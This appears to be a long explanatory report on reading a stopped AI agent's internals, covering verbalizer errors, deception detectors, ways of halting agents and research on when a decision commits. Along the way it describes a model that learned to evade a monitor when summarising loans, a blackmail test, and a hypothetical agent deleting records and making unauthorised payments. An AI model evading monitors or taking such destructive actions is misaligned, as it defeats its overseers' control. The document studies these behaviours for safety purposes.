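| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

The middle columns probably overstate how much is false, because a description can be correct about what the model expects to come next even though the preceding text may not support it. But many of the errors are inventions. One source text gave a performer's stage name as Jonn Hart and his real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that the passage was about a real name, but it contained the made-up names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

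This fits what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found with Opus 4.6. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names, and claims about quotations and other fine details were the least reliable. False claims were usually related to the text. For example, a passage about Korean historical records led to a mention of a real Korean chronicle that the passage didn't name.

Training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly constant as training went on, while Lek and colleagues, who trained their own autoencoders on three open models, saw more unsupported claims as the reconstructions improved. The two groups used different models and measures, so their results don't directly conflict. A likely reason is that the formula rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructor gets close to the activation, and an invented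 name of the right kind can help the reconstructor do that.

Researchers have found some ways to reduce these errors. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved, but when they used these rewards throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task so that it cleaned up a noisy copy of the activation using the description. Unsupported claims then increased less during training.

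### Repetition as a sign of truth

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to a specific claim if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. To test this rule, they described the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim in the final description also appeared in the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

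The rule has limits. The researchers could check only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was thinking. Neighbouring activations also have much in common, and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it could repeat a mistake.

Repeated sampling can make an oracle's answers more reliable, but it can also leave most cases without an answer. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a secret word ten times from the same activation and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. A single answer was right 46.6% of the time. The answers that passed the test were right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases produced one.

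### The right theme and the wrong supplier

Suppose the invoice agent is about to make payment 4, to a firm called Harlow Print, and the operator reads the description "preparing a supplier payment, next transfer to Mercer Freight". The description gets the general theme right, which would help someone who didn't know what the agent was doing. But it names the wrong firm, so it doesn't help the operator stop the payment. If the operator blocks transfers to Mercer Freight and lets the agent continue, the agent will still pay Harlow Print.

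Anthropic notes that factual errors are easy to catch by checking the original text. That works if Mercer Freight never appears in the transcript. But if it is another of the five suppliers, its name appears many times, and the check would not reveal the mistake.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested almost exactly this weakness on one released autoencoder, using the reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions better matched an activation. The correct description matched better in all 320 comparisons when the alternative described an activation from a different conversation, but in only 60.2% of comparisons (chance is 50%) when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false.

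That result comes from 35 comparisons and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 47% to 73%. Denamganaï also had to treat the verbalizer's description as the true one. Still, the reconstructor was barely better than guessing, even though it could compare each description with the actual activation, which a person can't do.

The operator should therefore take the supplier's name, the amount and the reference number from the log or the bank. A description is more useful for things the log may not contain, such as whether the agent thinks payment 2 has failed and is preparing to send it again. Even then, the operator would want a second kind of evidence, such as a set of replays, before relying on the description.

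### The cost of describing a whole run

The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every position of a 100,000-token run at one layer would therefore take

$$100{,}000 \times 500 = 50{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens},$$

or 500 times as much text as the run itself. If the developer's servers could write 10,000 tokens a second by working on many descriptions at once, the job would take about 83 minutes. At 100 tokens a second, it would take nearly six days. Another model would then have to read the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

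The developer also has to train the autoencoder in advance. For Gemma-3-27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Autoencoders seem to transfer well between versions of the same model, so the developer may not need a new one for every update.

During a stop, the developer could describe only the last 200 positions, which takes 100,000 tokens, or about ten seconds at the faster speed. But the agent may have made its decision much earlier, and describing random positions would probably miss it. If the decisive passage is 200 tokens long, 50 random positions out of 100,000 have only about a 10% chance of including any of it. In the blackmail test, the model openly mentioned its suspicion in some transcripts, but the 50 tokens that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked at random often missed that part.

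Averaging activations before describing them also saves time. Bazzani and Mossing tried this with stretches of up to 256 positions. At that width, the whole run needs 391 descriptions, or about 200,000 tokens, which would take 20 seconds at the faster speed. Averaging works well for something that persists, such as an invented result that runs through a long passage, but badly for something that appears briefly. Secret words were easiest to find at the start of a reply, and descriptions of wider stretches revealed them less often. A decision that shows up only around a short delete command could be missed in the same way.

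The developer could sensibly start by running a tool that needs little compute, such as a probe or the Jacobian lens, over the whole transcript, then generate descriptions only for the positions it picks out. An oracle can also take many activations at once and give a short answer, so a few specific questions take little compute. With payment 3 due at midnight, the developer might have hours for this work. The second agent's activations need separate readings, and that agent will keep writing to the suppliers in the meantime unless the operator has stopped it too.

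## The case against waiting for a map: stop first, and make actions reversible

People who hold the fourth view would stop both of the firm's agents at the first sign of trouble and look for the reasons afterwards. They doubt that any reading will soon be reliable enough to justify waiting. They also think good engineering can limit the harm an agent does, even when nobody understands why it acted.

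### Why a clean reading proves little

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) says he no longer believes that reading a model's internals is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The tools make errors and miss concepts that a model spreads across many of its numbers. Models also seem to contain a long tail of special cases and half-learned habits alongside the tidier structure that researchers can follow. A tool that finds a plan to deceive provides evidence of one, but it is hard to prove that no plan exists, because the tool may have missed it. Nanda asks how much of a model someone would have to understand to rule out such a plan, and whether even 99.99% would be enough.

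In the comments on the essay, one reader suggested that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another reader answered that existing explanations cover only tiny parts of a model and account for at most 20% to 50% of those parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that an explanation can also be plausible without being faithful to what the model does, and that researchers find it hard to tell the difference.

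Nanda is writing about systems much more intelligent than people, and he thinks tests of their outward behaviour would be unreliable too. The invoice agent is an easier case, but a tool can also miss something in a less capable model, so the operator still can't treat a clean reading as proof that nothing is wrong.

### No record of true intentions

An operator could accept a tool that misses things if they knew how often it did. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody can yet measure how often a tool misses strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. To measure it, researchers would need examples they could confidently label as deceptive or honest.

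One of their cases is a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from the other nationalities in more critical language. We can't tell from the summaries alone whether it was planning to fool the monitor or had just picked up a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly.

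Researchers often try to get around this by training a model to have a known secret or motive, as in the tests of the Jacobian lens and the activation oracles. Smith and colleagues object that such training may produce only a reflex. Finding out whether a model holds a planted belief also requires the same kinds of evidence as for any other model. One group found that planting false beliefs sometimes failed, especially when the belief was implausible.

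The problem is less serious for actions than for motives. If a tool predicts that the invoice agent will delete the supplier records within the next 200 tokens, the developer can compare that prediction with what happens in replays. Over many runs, this would show how often the tool misses a deletion. The developer has no similar way to check a tool's account of why the agent had letters sent. Similarly, Smith and colleagues think agents may be easier to study than chatbots because an agent's actions can contradict what it has written.

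### Alarms and all-clears

An incomplete reading can still raise an alarm. Google DeepMind's interpretability team now aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". It looks for evidence about what caused one incident and does not try to prove that a model is safe. Nanda (2025) describes the same change of direction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

Suppose the invoice agent has done something odd, and the operator thinks there is a 10% chance that it is about to do something harmful. A tool raises an alarm in 60% of harmful cases and 5% of harmless ones. If it raises an alarm, the chance of harm becomes

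$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.60}{0.10 \times 0.60 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 0.57,$$

and if it doesn't, the chance becomes

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.40}{0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 0.045.$$

An alarm raises the risk from 10% to more than 50%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it only to 4.5%. If the tool really catches only 10% of harmful cases, an alarm raises the risk to 18%, and the absence of one lowers it only to 9.5%. The developer can measure false alarms on thousands of ordinary runs, but Smith and colleagues think nobody can measure the share of deception cases the tool catches. The operator therefore cannot know whether the risk without an alarm is 4.5% or 9.5%.

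The costs matter too. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent is about to do harm, $L$ the loss if it does so while the operator waits for a reading, and $c$ the cost of stopping it. Stopping at once is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

If a stop costs £50 of staff time and the possible loss is £5,000, the operator should stop the agent whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. In the example, the chance is above 1% with or without an alarm, so there is no reason to wait for the reading, which could not change the decision. This would be different if stopping were expensive, for example because it left a database half changed.

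A partial reading can also do harm if people trust it too much. One commenter on Nanda's essay, who has worked in neuroscience, worries that developers will wrongly assume their tools catch everything and make decisions on that basis. Another commenter, who works on AI control (safeguards meant to work even if a model is trying to cause harm), says his group's research has basically assumed that nobody can monitor the model's reasoning.

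Nanda still wants to include reading models among several imperfect defences. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said he had been converted to probes because they are simple and they work. But he wrote in reply to a comment on his essay that he would be shocked if probes reached more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models. A probe that takes little compute and runs all the time suits the stop-first view well, provided the operator uses it to trigger stops and never to delay them.

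### Four ways to stop

An operator can stop an agent by freezing its processes, killing them, cutting off their network access and credentials, or letting the current steps finish.

When an operator freezes a process, the operating system gives it no more processor time but keeps its memory, so it can later continue from the same instruction. Freezing is the best method for taking a snapshot, because the operator can copy a frozen virtual machine whole. But outside systems keep running, so connections time out and login sessions expire. A process frozen in the middle of a database change may keep everyone else locked out of the affected records. If the operator resumes the agent hours later, it will be working from old information.

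Killing a process discards its memory but leaves files, saved transcripts and anything else on disk. A database normally reverses a half-finished change when the program making it disconnects, but only if the program grouped its commands into a single transaction. Otherwise, the changes made by commands that have already run remain. If the operator killed the agent partway through deleting five suppliers one by one, two might be gone and three still there. Programs that the agent started may keep running, and some systems automatically restart a program that stops.

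Cutting off an agent's network and credentials leaves its processes running but stops them from reaching outside systems. This is often the right choice if the agent may be leaking confidential data. The agent can still change files on its own machine. If the model runs on someone else's servers, the harness can't reach it either, and the agent soon stops. If the model runs on the same machine, the agent can continue and try another route when its calls fail. An agent that was halfway through changing an outside system can no longer finish or reverse the change. Some access tokens, which are temporary passes, also work until they expire, even after the operator revokes the credentials.

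If the operator lets current steps finish, which engineers call draining, the harness waits for the calls it has already sent but sends no new ones. Draining leaves the fewest unanswered questions and the most complete transcript, but it is the wrong choice if one of those calls is harmful. It also needs a time limit, because a slow call could delay the stop indefinitely.

The invoice agent would be in a different position under each method:

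| | Freeze | Kill | Cut off | Let current steps finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's answer on payment 2 | May arrive but go unread, or the connection may time out | Lost to the agent | Lost, unless it came before the cut | Normally arrives |
| Payment 3 | Goes out at midnight | Goes out at midnight | Goes out at midnight | Goes out at midnight |
| Letters to suppliers | Continue, unless the operator also freezes the second agent | Continue, unless the operator also kills the second agent | Stop if the second agent loses its access too | The letter being sent goes out; later ones don't if the second agent also drains |
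| Payments 4 and 5 | On hold | Don't go out, unless something restarts the agent | Fail if the agent tries to send them | Don't go out |
| Deleting the supplier records | On hold | Doesn't happen, unless something restarts the agent | Could still happen if the model and the records are on the agent's machine | Doesn't happen, because the harness has not sent the command |
| What is left to study | Memory and files of the harness and sandbox | Only what was on disk | Everything, though it changes as the agent reacts | A fuller transcript from slightly after the stop |

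Before revoking the agent's access, the firm should make sure that someone can still log in to the bank to cancel payment 3.

Combining the methods would be sensible here. The operator could set both harnesses to refuse new calls, wait up to a minute for a response to payment 2, then freeze and copy the machines while a colleague calls the bank about payment 3. If the agent were sending customers' bank details to a stranger, even a minute would be too long, and the operator should cut its access at once.

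### Restarting without paying twice

After a kill or a cut, the operator doesn't know whether the bank made payment 2. The same uncertainty arises when a network loses a reply. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested how agents deal with it. They ran each task twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault, to tell whether an agent couldn't recover from the fault or couldn't do the task at all. In the main experiment, the outside service carried out a request but its reply never reached the agent.

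The experiment used two small Llama models and 12 tasks, including a wire transfer and a subscription renewal. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs. When the reply went missing, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases where the normal run had succeeded. A recovery counted only if the agent completed the task without duplicating anything.

Sah and colleagues compared three methods of recovery:

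| Method | Recovered, among tasks the agent could do normally | Runs with a duplicate action |
|---|---|---|
| Try again, up to three times | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Attach an identifier to each request | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Keep a local log of requests | 43.9% | 51.7% |

The log in the last row is a simple write-ahead log. In a full version, the harness records what it is about to do, confirms that the entry is saved to disk, and only then sends the request. It adds the result when one arrives. An operator can then find unresolved actions, such as payment 2, without reading the agent's trace or activations.

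In the experiment, however, the logging method could not query the service to find out what had happened, so it usually tried again and did barely better than plain retrying. An operator with such a log still has to check each unresolved entry with the relevant service. Sah and colleagues found that these checks made recovery substantially safer.

Stately recommends attaching these identifiers, called idempotency keys, to each call. They worked perfectly in the three tasks whose services supported them. On the wire transfer, for example, the recovery rate rose from 65% to 100%. Three other services were safe for different reasons, such as a database that did not apply the same change twice. The remaining six had no protection, and in five of those, every run with a retry produced a duplicate.

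The firm should therefore ask its bank whether it recognises such identifiers before letting an agent make payments. The harness must also reuse the same identifier when it repeats a request. If it computes the identifier from the payment details and the agent rewords the reference, the identifier will change and the bank will treat the repeated request as a new payment.

The benefit of identifiers varied so much between tasks that the average is uncertain, with a 95% range from zero to 24 percentage points. The models were also small, though Sah and colleagues saw a similar gap in commercial models between doing a task and recovering from a fault. A more capable model would still have to check before retrying to prevent duplicates at an unprotected service.

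The timing of the fault also mattered. Agents that could do the task made no duplicates when the fault occurred before the service had changed anything, but all three methods failed when it occurred partway through a change with several parts. That is a good reason to group such a change into a single transaction, or to let it finish before stopping the agent, unless the change itself is the problem.

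### Holding actions and compensating for them

A harness can also hold actions for a set time before releasing them. If letters to suppliers wait in an outbox for two hours, and the second agent writes 12 an hour, about 24 letters are waiting at any moment. An operator who notices a problem within two hours of the first bad letter can delete all the bad ones before anyone reads them. The bank's midnight schedule happens to give payment 3 the same kind of delay. A hold lowers the possible loss from waiting for a map, but it slows everything down and doesn't help if people notice the problem after the release.

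For actions that have already taken effect, an operator can try to compensate. The idea comes from databases. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, were trying to solve the problem of long transactions, which tie up a database and delay shorter ones. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, which they called a saga. Other users' transactions can run in between. Each step $T_i$ has a compensating step $C_i$ where one is needed. If the saga stops after step $j$, the system runs

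$$T_1,\, T_2,\, \ldots,\, T_j,\, C_j,\, \ldots,\, C_2,\, C_1.$$

The saga then either completes or compensates for the steps it has already taken. In the invoice example, the firm would cancel payment 3, ask the bank to recall payment 2 if it went through, and ask the first supplier for a refund. Compensation doesn't restore the past exactly, since the first supplier may be slow to refund the money and will have seen the mistake. A compensating step can also fail, so the harness has to log and check it like any other action.

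Several research systems apply these ideas to agents. *SagaLLM* (2025) writes the compensating steps when it plans the task and runs them in reverse order if something fails. *STRATUS* groups actions into limited transactions and keeps a stack of what the agent has done. If a measure of severity gets worse, a separate undo agent reverses the latest transaction. *POLAR* (2026) notes that people can audit the rollback in such systems only after the actions have run. It instead works out a sequence of reversing steps before each call and rejects the call if its reversibility score is too low.

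Other designs let the agent decide when to go back. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool that returns it to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong, and the agent has to give a reason for using it. The tool may help an agent that notices its own mistake, but an agent that sees nothing wrong with deleting the supplier records would have no reason to use it.

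Few designs for long-running agents include any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents' memory and state, found only 27 that offered any kind of rollback.

### Actions that nobody can undo

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether an operator can reverse their effects in the world. An operator can restore an edited file exactly from a copy and make up for a mistaken payment with a refund, but some actions have no remedy, or only one that costs too much.

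Disclosing information is one of the clearest cases of an irreversible action. If the second agent has sent one supplier's bank details to another supplier, the firm can apologise and ask the recipient to delete the message, but the recipient has still seen the details. Deleting the only copy of a record is also irreversible, and so is publishing code once strangers have downloaded it. The firm can get a payment back only if the recipient cooperates or the bank can force a refund.

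*Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that each tool call carry a standard declaration of how reversible it is, which explicitly covers disclosure. A harness could use these declarations to run reversible actions immediately, hold those that need a compensating action to undo them, and ask a person before taking permanent ones. The Model Context Protocol already has labels for tools that only read data or can destroy it, but includes a warning not to trust them unless the source is trustworthy. The labels also describe only one call at a time. Exporting the supplier list to a folder is reversible on its own, but not if the folder is public and someone copies the list.

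An agent restored from an old snapshot may also repeat an irreversible action. *Can You Undo It?* describes several systems, including *ACRFence*, which records irreversible effects separately so that the harness can limit repeats.

None of these designs shows whether it is safe to restart the agent. If the invoice agent is disposed to delete records, backups limit the damage, but the agent may try again each time someone restarts it. The operator still needs to find the cause, using replays, the trace or activations. Stopping the agent first lets the operator do this without a deadline, once someone has cancelled payment 3.

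### What European law requires

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets logging and stopping rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in judging creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state", in the wording of the European Commission's *Article 14* page. They must also be able to override or reverse its output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

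These articles don't require a complete record of the system's internal state or a reading of its intentions. The stop provision doesn't define a safe state, but for an agent that changes databases, a button that kills the process and leaves a change half made would probably not meet the requirement.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems in the act's list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so the firm would have to decide for itself how much to log and how to stop the agent safely.

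## Whether there is a settled decision or goal to read at a given moment

A snapshot can show a plan only if the model has one at that moment. If the invoice agent is still undecided about the supplier records when the operator presses stop, even a perfect reading of the snapshot would find no decision. The operator might then resume the agent and lose the records anyway.

Researchers can measure when a model's choice of action settles, at least in simple settings. The most detailed measurements come from an agent navigating a small maze.

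### How a decision forms in a maze

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion weights. The model moves through a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text, where it has to collect a key to get through a locked door that blocks the way to the goal. At each step it sees the whole grid and whether it has the key, but not its earlier moves. It writes a reasoning trace, typically about 1,500 tokens long, and then chooses to move left, right, up or down.

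Okcu and colleagues measured which move the model favoured partway through a trace by cutting the trace off, adding a fixed text that forced an immediate answer, and comparing the scores of the four moves. They did this at up to 80 points in each trace, usually 20 tokens apart, for 1,276 decisions from 95 runs through the maze.

The commitment point is the earliest of these points after which the favoured move never changes again:

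$$k^{\text{com}} = \min\{k : \hat{a}_{k'} = \hat{a}_k \text{ for all } k' \geq k\}$$

Here $\hat{a}_k$ is the move with the highest score at point $k$. If the highest-scoring moves at six successive points are up, left, up, right, right and right, the model commits at the fourth point, after three switches.

Over the first tenth of the trace, the model gave the move it eventually made an average probability of 0.35, compared with 0.25 for a blind guess. Over the final quarter, the average was 0.92. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the trace, and the model switched its favoured move an average of 6.0 times before committing.

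Even the small early lead partly reflects a default toward moving right. Before any reasoning, the model gave "right" a probability of 0.66 in decisions that ended with a move to the right. In decisions that ended with up or down, it initially gave the eventual move a probability of only 0.14.

The choice settled gradually. In the first tenth of the trace, the favoured move had a 13.3% chance of changing by the next check, and this fell to 1.9% by the last tenth. The median commitment point also rose with length, from 0.32 in the shortest quarter of traces to 0.60 in the longest.

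### Stopping early and stopping late

An operator who stopped this agent 20% through a trace would usually be too early to find a decision. Half of the commitment points came after 49% of the trace, and the model would typically still switch several times. A tool might correctly report that the model was leaning towards "right", but the operator would be wrong to treat that as the agent's plan.

A snapshot taken 80% of the way through a trace would usually contain a decision. In the median case, the probability of the eventual move rose above 0.8 at 65% of the way through and stayed above it.

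A model can still switch moves after it becomes confident in one. When the final move already had a probability above 0.9, the model later switched at least once in 8.9% of cases. The risk would be somewhat higher for an operator, who doesn't know which move will be the final one and will sometimes stop an agent that is confident in a move it would later abandon.

The trace often doesn't show that the model has settled. Okcu and colleagues found 753 decisions in which a concluding sentence named the eventual move and no later sentence named a different one. In all but one of these, the forced choices had settled before the concluding sentence appeared, by a median of 523 tokens.

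The strict definition explains part of that lead, since a single later mention of another move rules a sentence out. The model had often discussed possible moves much earlier, and only 37% of decisions settled before the trace mentioned any move as a candidate. Someone reading the trace at the halfway point might well see the eventual move among the options, but no sign that the model had already settled on it.

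The operator of the invoice agent could also use forced choices, by restoring a copy of it, ending its reasoning at the point of the stop and making it write its next tool call immediately. Unlike full replays alone, this can help show whether the agent was already disposed to delete the records when it was stopped. If it deletes them in 83 of 100 full replays and in about 80 of 100 forced choices, it probably was. If it does so in only 10 of the forced choices, most of the risk comes from reasoning it hadn't yet written.

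The method is harder to apply outside a maze. Okcu and colleagues had only four moves to compare, while the invoice agent could write countless different commands. Forcing an answer may also produce one the model would not have considered at that stage. The forced choice matched the real move in every decision at the last point checked in each trace, but there is no real move to compare it with at earlier points.

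Nobody can locate the commitment point, after which the agent's favoured action no longer changes, until the trace is finished. If an operator restores the invoice agent twice from the same snapshot, one copy may settle on an action immediately while the other switches between actions several times. A stopped agent is therefore settled only to a degree, and one way to measure this is the share of replays in which the favoured action never changes after the stop.

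### When beliefs don't predict the action

An operator might try to predict the agent's action from what it believes and prefers. Okcu and colleagues used a larger set of 3,194 decisions to test how well the agent's actions fit estimates of its beliefs and preferences. They used probes to estimate the agent's beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They then inferred from its moves how much it valued each situation.

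They illustrate the calculation with an invented case, in which the agent is unsure which of nine squares it is on. Given that uncertainty, moving right has an expected value of 2.47, and the best move, up, has 3.95. If the agent could learn its position before choosing, it could expect 5.34. It moves right and so loses

$$5.34 - 2.47 = \underbrace{(3.95 - 2.47)}_{1.48} + \underbrace{(5.34 - 3.95)}_{1.39}.$$

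The first part, 1.48, is the belief-action gap, what the agent loses by not acting on its own beliefs. The second part is what it loses by not knowing where it is.

In the real data, the average belief-action gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The estimates of the agent's beliefs also became less precise. The probe for its position identified the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% of the time after. Reasoning therefore seems to have made the agent's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

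The sizes of these gaps are rough because the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of unseen moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, with four moves to choose from. The probes could also have become less accurate because the model was storing the same information differently.

Asking the model directly gave three clearer examples, in which it correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but still chose to move that way. In a smaller set of decisions, Okcu and colleagues asked about six facts throughout the trace, such as whether there was a wall to the left. The favoured move changed 682 times, but the model started or stopped being right about at least one of the facts in only 14 of those cases. Most of the changes were therefore evidently not corrections of a misread maze.

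Larger models can also fail to act on what they have worked out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a problem in which Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly gave a wrong answer, such as 48, although its written calculations kept producing the right one, 24. They had suspected that the model had memorised wrong answers to some problems. So even if an operator learns that the invoice agent knows the auditors need the supplier records, the operator can't conclude that the agent will keep them.

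### Why a readable decision may not control the action

A tool can find information about a decision in a model's activations even if changing those activations would not change the decision. Okcu and colleagues tried to change an agent's choice by editing its reasoning text and by editing its activations, and compared the two methods.

For the text, they took 396 pairs of decisions and combined the maze position from one with part of the reasoning from the other, which had ended in a different move. The model gave the move that matched the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that matched the actual position only 0.13 to 0.17. This held even when they used only the first tenth of the borrowed reasoning. That is surprising because the model normally gives its own eventual move a probability of only about 0.35 that early, so these pairs may not have been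 typical decisions.

A single sentence could also redirect the model. Okcu and colleagues added one saying that the model should double-check and that its second-favourite move was correct. When the probability of the move it had originally gone on to make was below 0.7, the model switched to the suggested move every time. At 0.95 or above, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence that named no move changed the model's choice in 9.6% of cases, so an operator who adds even a neutral remark to a restored agent may change what it does.

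A small model could estimate how decided the agent was from its activations over the last 12 tokens of reasoning before the forced answer, with a correlation of 0.77 between the estimates and the actual values. But adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same as adding a random direction of equal size. Replacing all 12 tokens' activations at one layer with those from another decision worked better, but still produced the intended move in only 20.8% of cases.

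Changing a readable pattern may have no effect for at least two reasons. The pattern could be a by-product that later layers ignore, or it could be one of several copies of the information. Editing the activations for 12 tokens leaves those for hundreds of earlier tokens unchanged, and the model can still use these through attention. Replacing the text changes the activations at every layer for all of those tokens.

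The failed edits are therefore weak evidence that the activations don't matter. Also, the small model could read from the 12 tokens how decided the agent was, which is different from which move it had chosen. Okcu and colleagues claim only that their particular edits did not reliably control the action.

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B to write plans and found a similar separation. Probes could sometimes tell valid actions from invalid ones even when the model's probabilities for those actions did not distinguish them well.

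These results favour saving the text over relying on a reading of a few activations, but the text may not state the decision. In the maze, the reasoning strongly influenced the model's choice hundreds of tokens before any sentence clearly stated it.

### Planning a rhyme before writing the line

The maze agent chooses one move at a time, so that experiment doesn't show whether a model prepares for something it will write later. Rhyme is a better test, because a poet who doesn't think about the last word until reaching it may find that no rhyme fits.

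In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the middle of the line changed as well as its last word. They also inserted unrelated words into 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

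Researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They split planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents a later word, or some property of it, in advance. In backward planning, the model uses this representation to choose the words in between.

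To test for both, they averaged a model's activations at the end of 85 first lines that called for one rhyme, such as "-ing", and 85 that called for another, such as "-ight". They then added the scaled difference to the activation at a single token:

$$\mathbf{s} = 1.5\,(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{-ing}})$$

After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the edit, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". This kind of edit produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed in nearly all the models, except those that normally rhymed worst.

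Maar and colleagues also checked that the edit affected more than the last word. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the second line. All 23 models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line already favoured that rhyme. Edits to the activations had a similar effect on answers to simple questions. When an edit favoured an answer such as "heart" over "eye", the model became more likely to write "a" instead of "an" before the noun.

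The plan's location varied between models. The edit worked at the last word of the first line in every model, but it had a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. A developer would therefore need to know where a model stores such plans before concluding that it has none.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the original experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, using the tool that turns activations into descriptions and back. The tool's descriptions of the activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited these descriptions, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then added the resulting difference to the model's activations, as in their test with odd and even numbers.

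The edit worked about half the time. At sufficient strength, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became about equally common. Some new lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation completely, instead of adding the difference, did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. On Haiku 3.5, complete replacement consistently produced "mouse" at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

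The edits show that the descriptions captured something the model was using. The failures may mean that the plan in Opus 4.6 is mostly at another layer or spread over several tokens, or that the tool rebuilt it imperfectly. An operator should therefore treat a description of a plan as partial, even when the plan is only a few words long.

### Reading several moves ahead

An operator would like to know more than the agent's next few words. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to read up to ten future moves from gpt-oss-20b's activations. They also used mazes, 7 to 15 squares on a side.

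They trained a probe on 3,000 runs and tested it on 300 others. It used activations from three tokens, taken either just before the model began reasoning or just after it finished. The probe had to predict all ten moves at once, so it could not use its guess for one move to work out the next. The table shows how often its best version got every move right up to a given point:

| Moves predicted correctly in a row | Activations from before reasoning | Activations from after reasoning | Blind guessing |
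|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | Less than 7.3% | 0.10% |
| 6 | 5.0% | Less than 5.0% | 0.02% |
| 7 | 3.8% | Less than 3.8% | 0.006% |

The last column is $0.25^N$, the chance of guessing $N$ moves blindly. At five moves, the probe did about 75 times better than this, but blind guessing is too easy a comparison because paths through a maze often go straight. If the agent repeats its previous move 60% of the time, someone who picked a direction at random and guessed it five times in a row would be right about 3.2% of the time ($0.25 \times 0.6^4$). The probe would be only about twice as accurate as that.

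The probe probably wasn't solving the mazes itself, since larger probes did not consistently do better than smaller ones. But it might have detected a maze's layout and a few sensible routes through it, rather than a route the agent had chosen. The agent chooses one move at a time, so seven correct predictions do not prove that it had planned seven moves at the start.

Reasoning made the next few moves easier to read and the later ones harder. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it shifts the model's activations away from the wider surroundings and towards the immediate choice. If the invoice agent works the same way, readings taken just before a tool call might predict that call well but the rest of the afternoon's work poorly.

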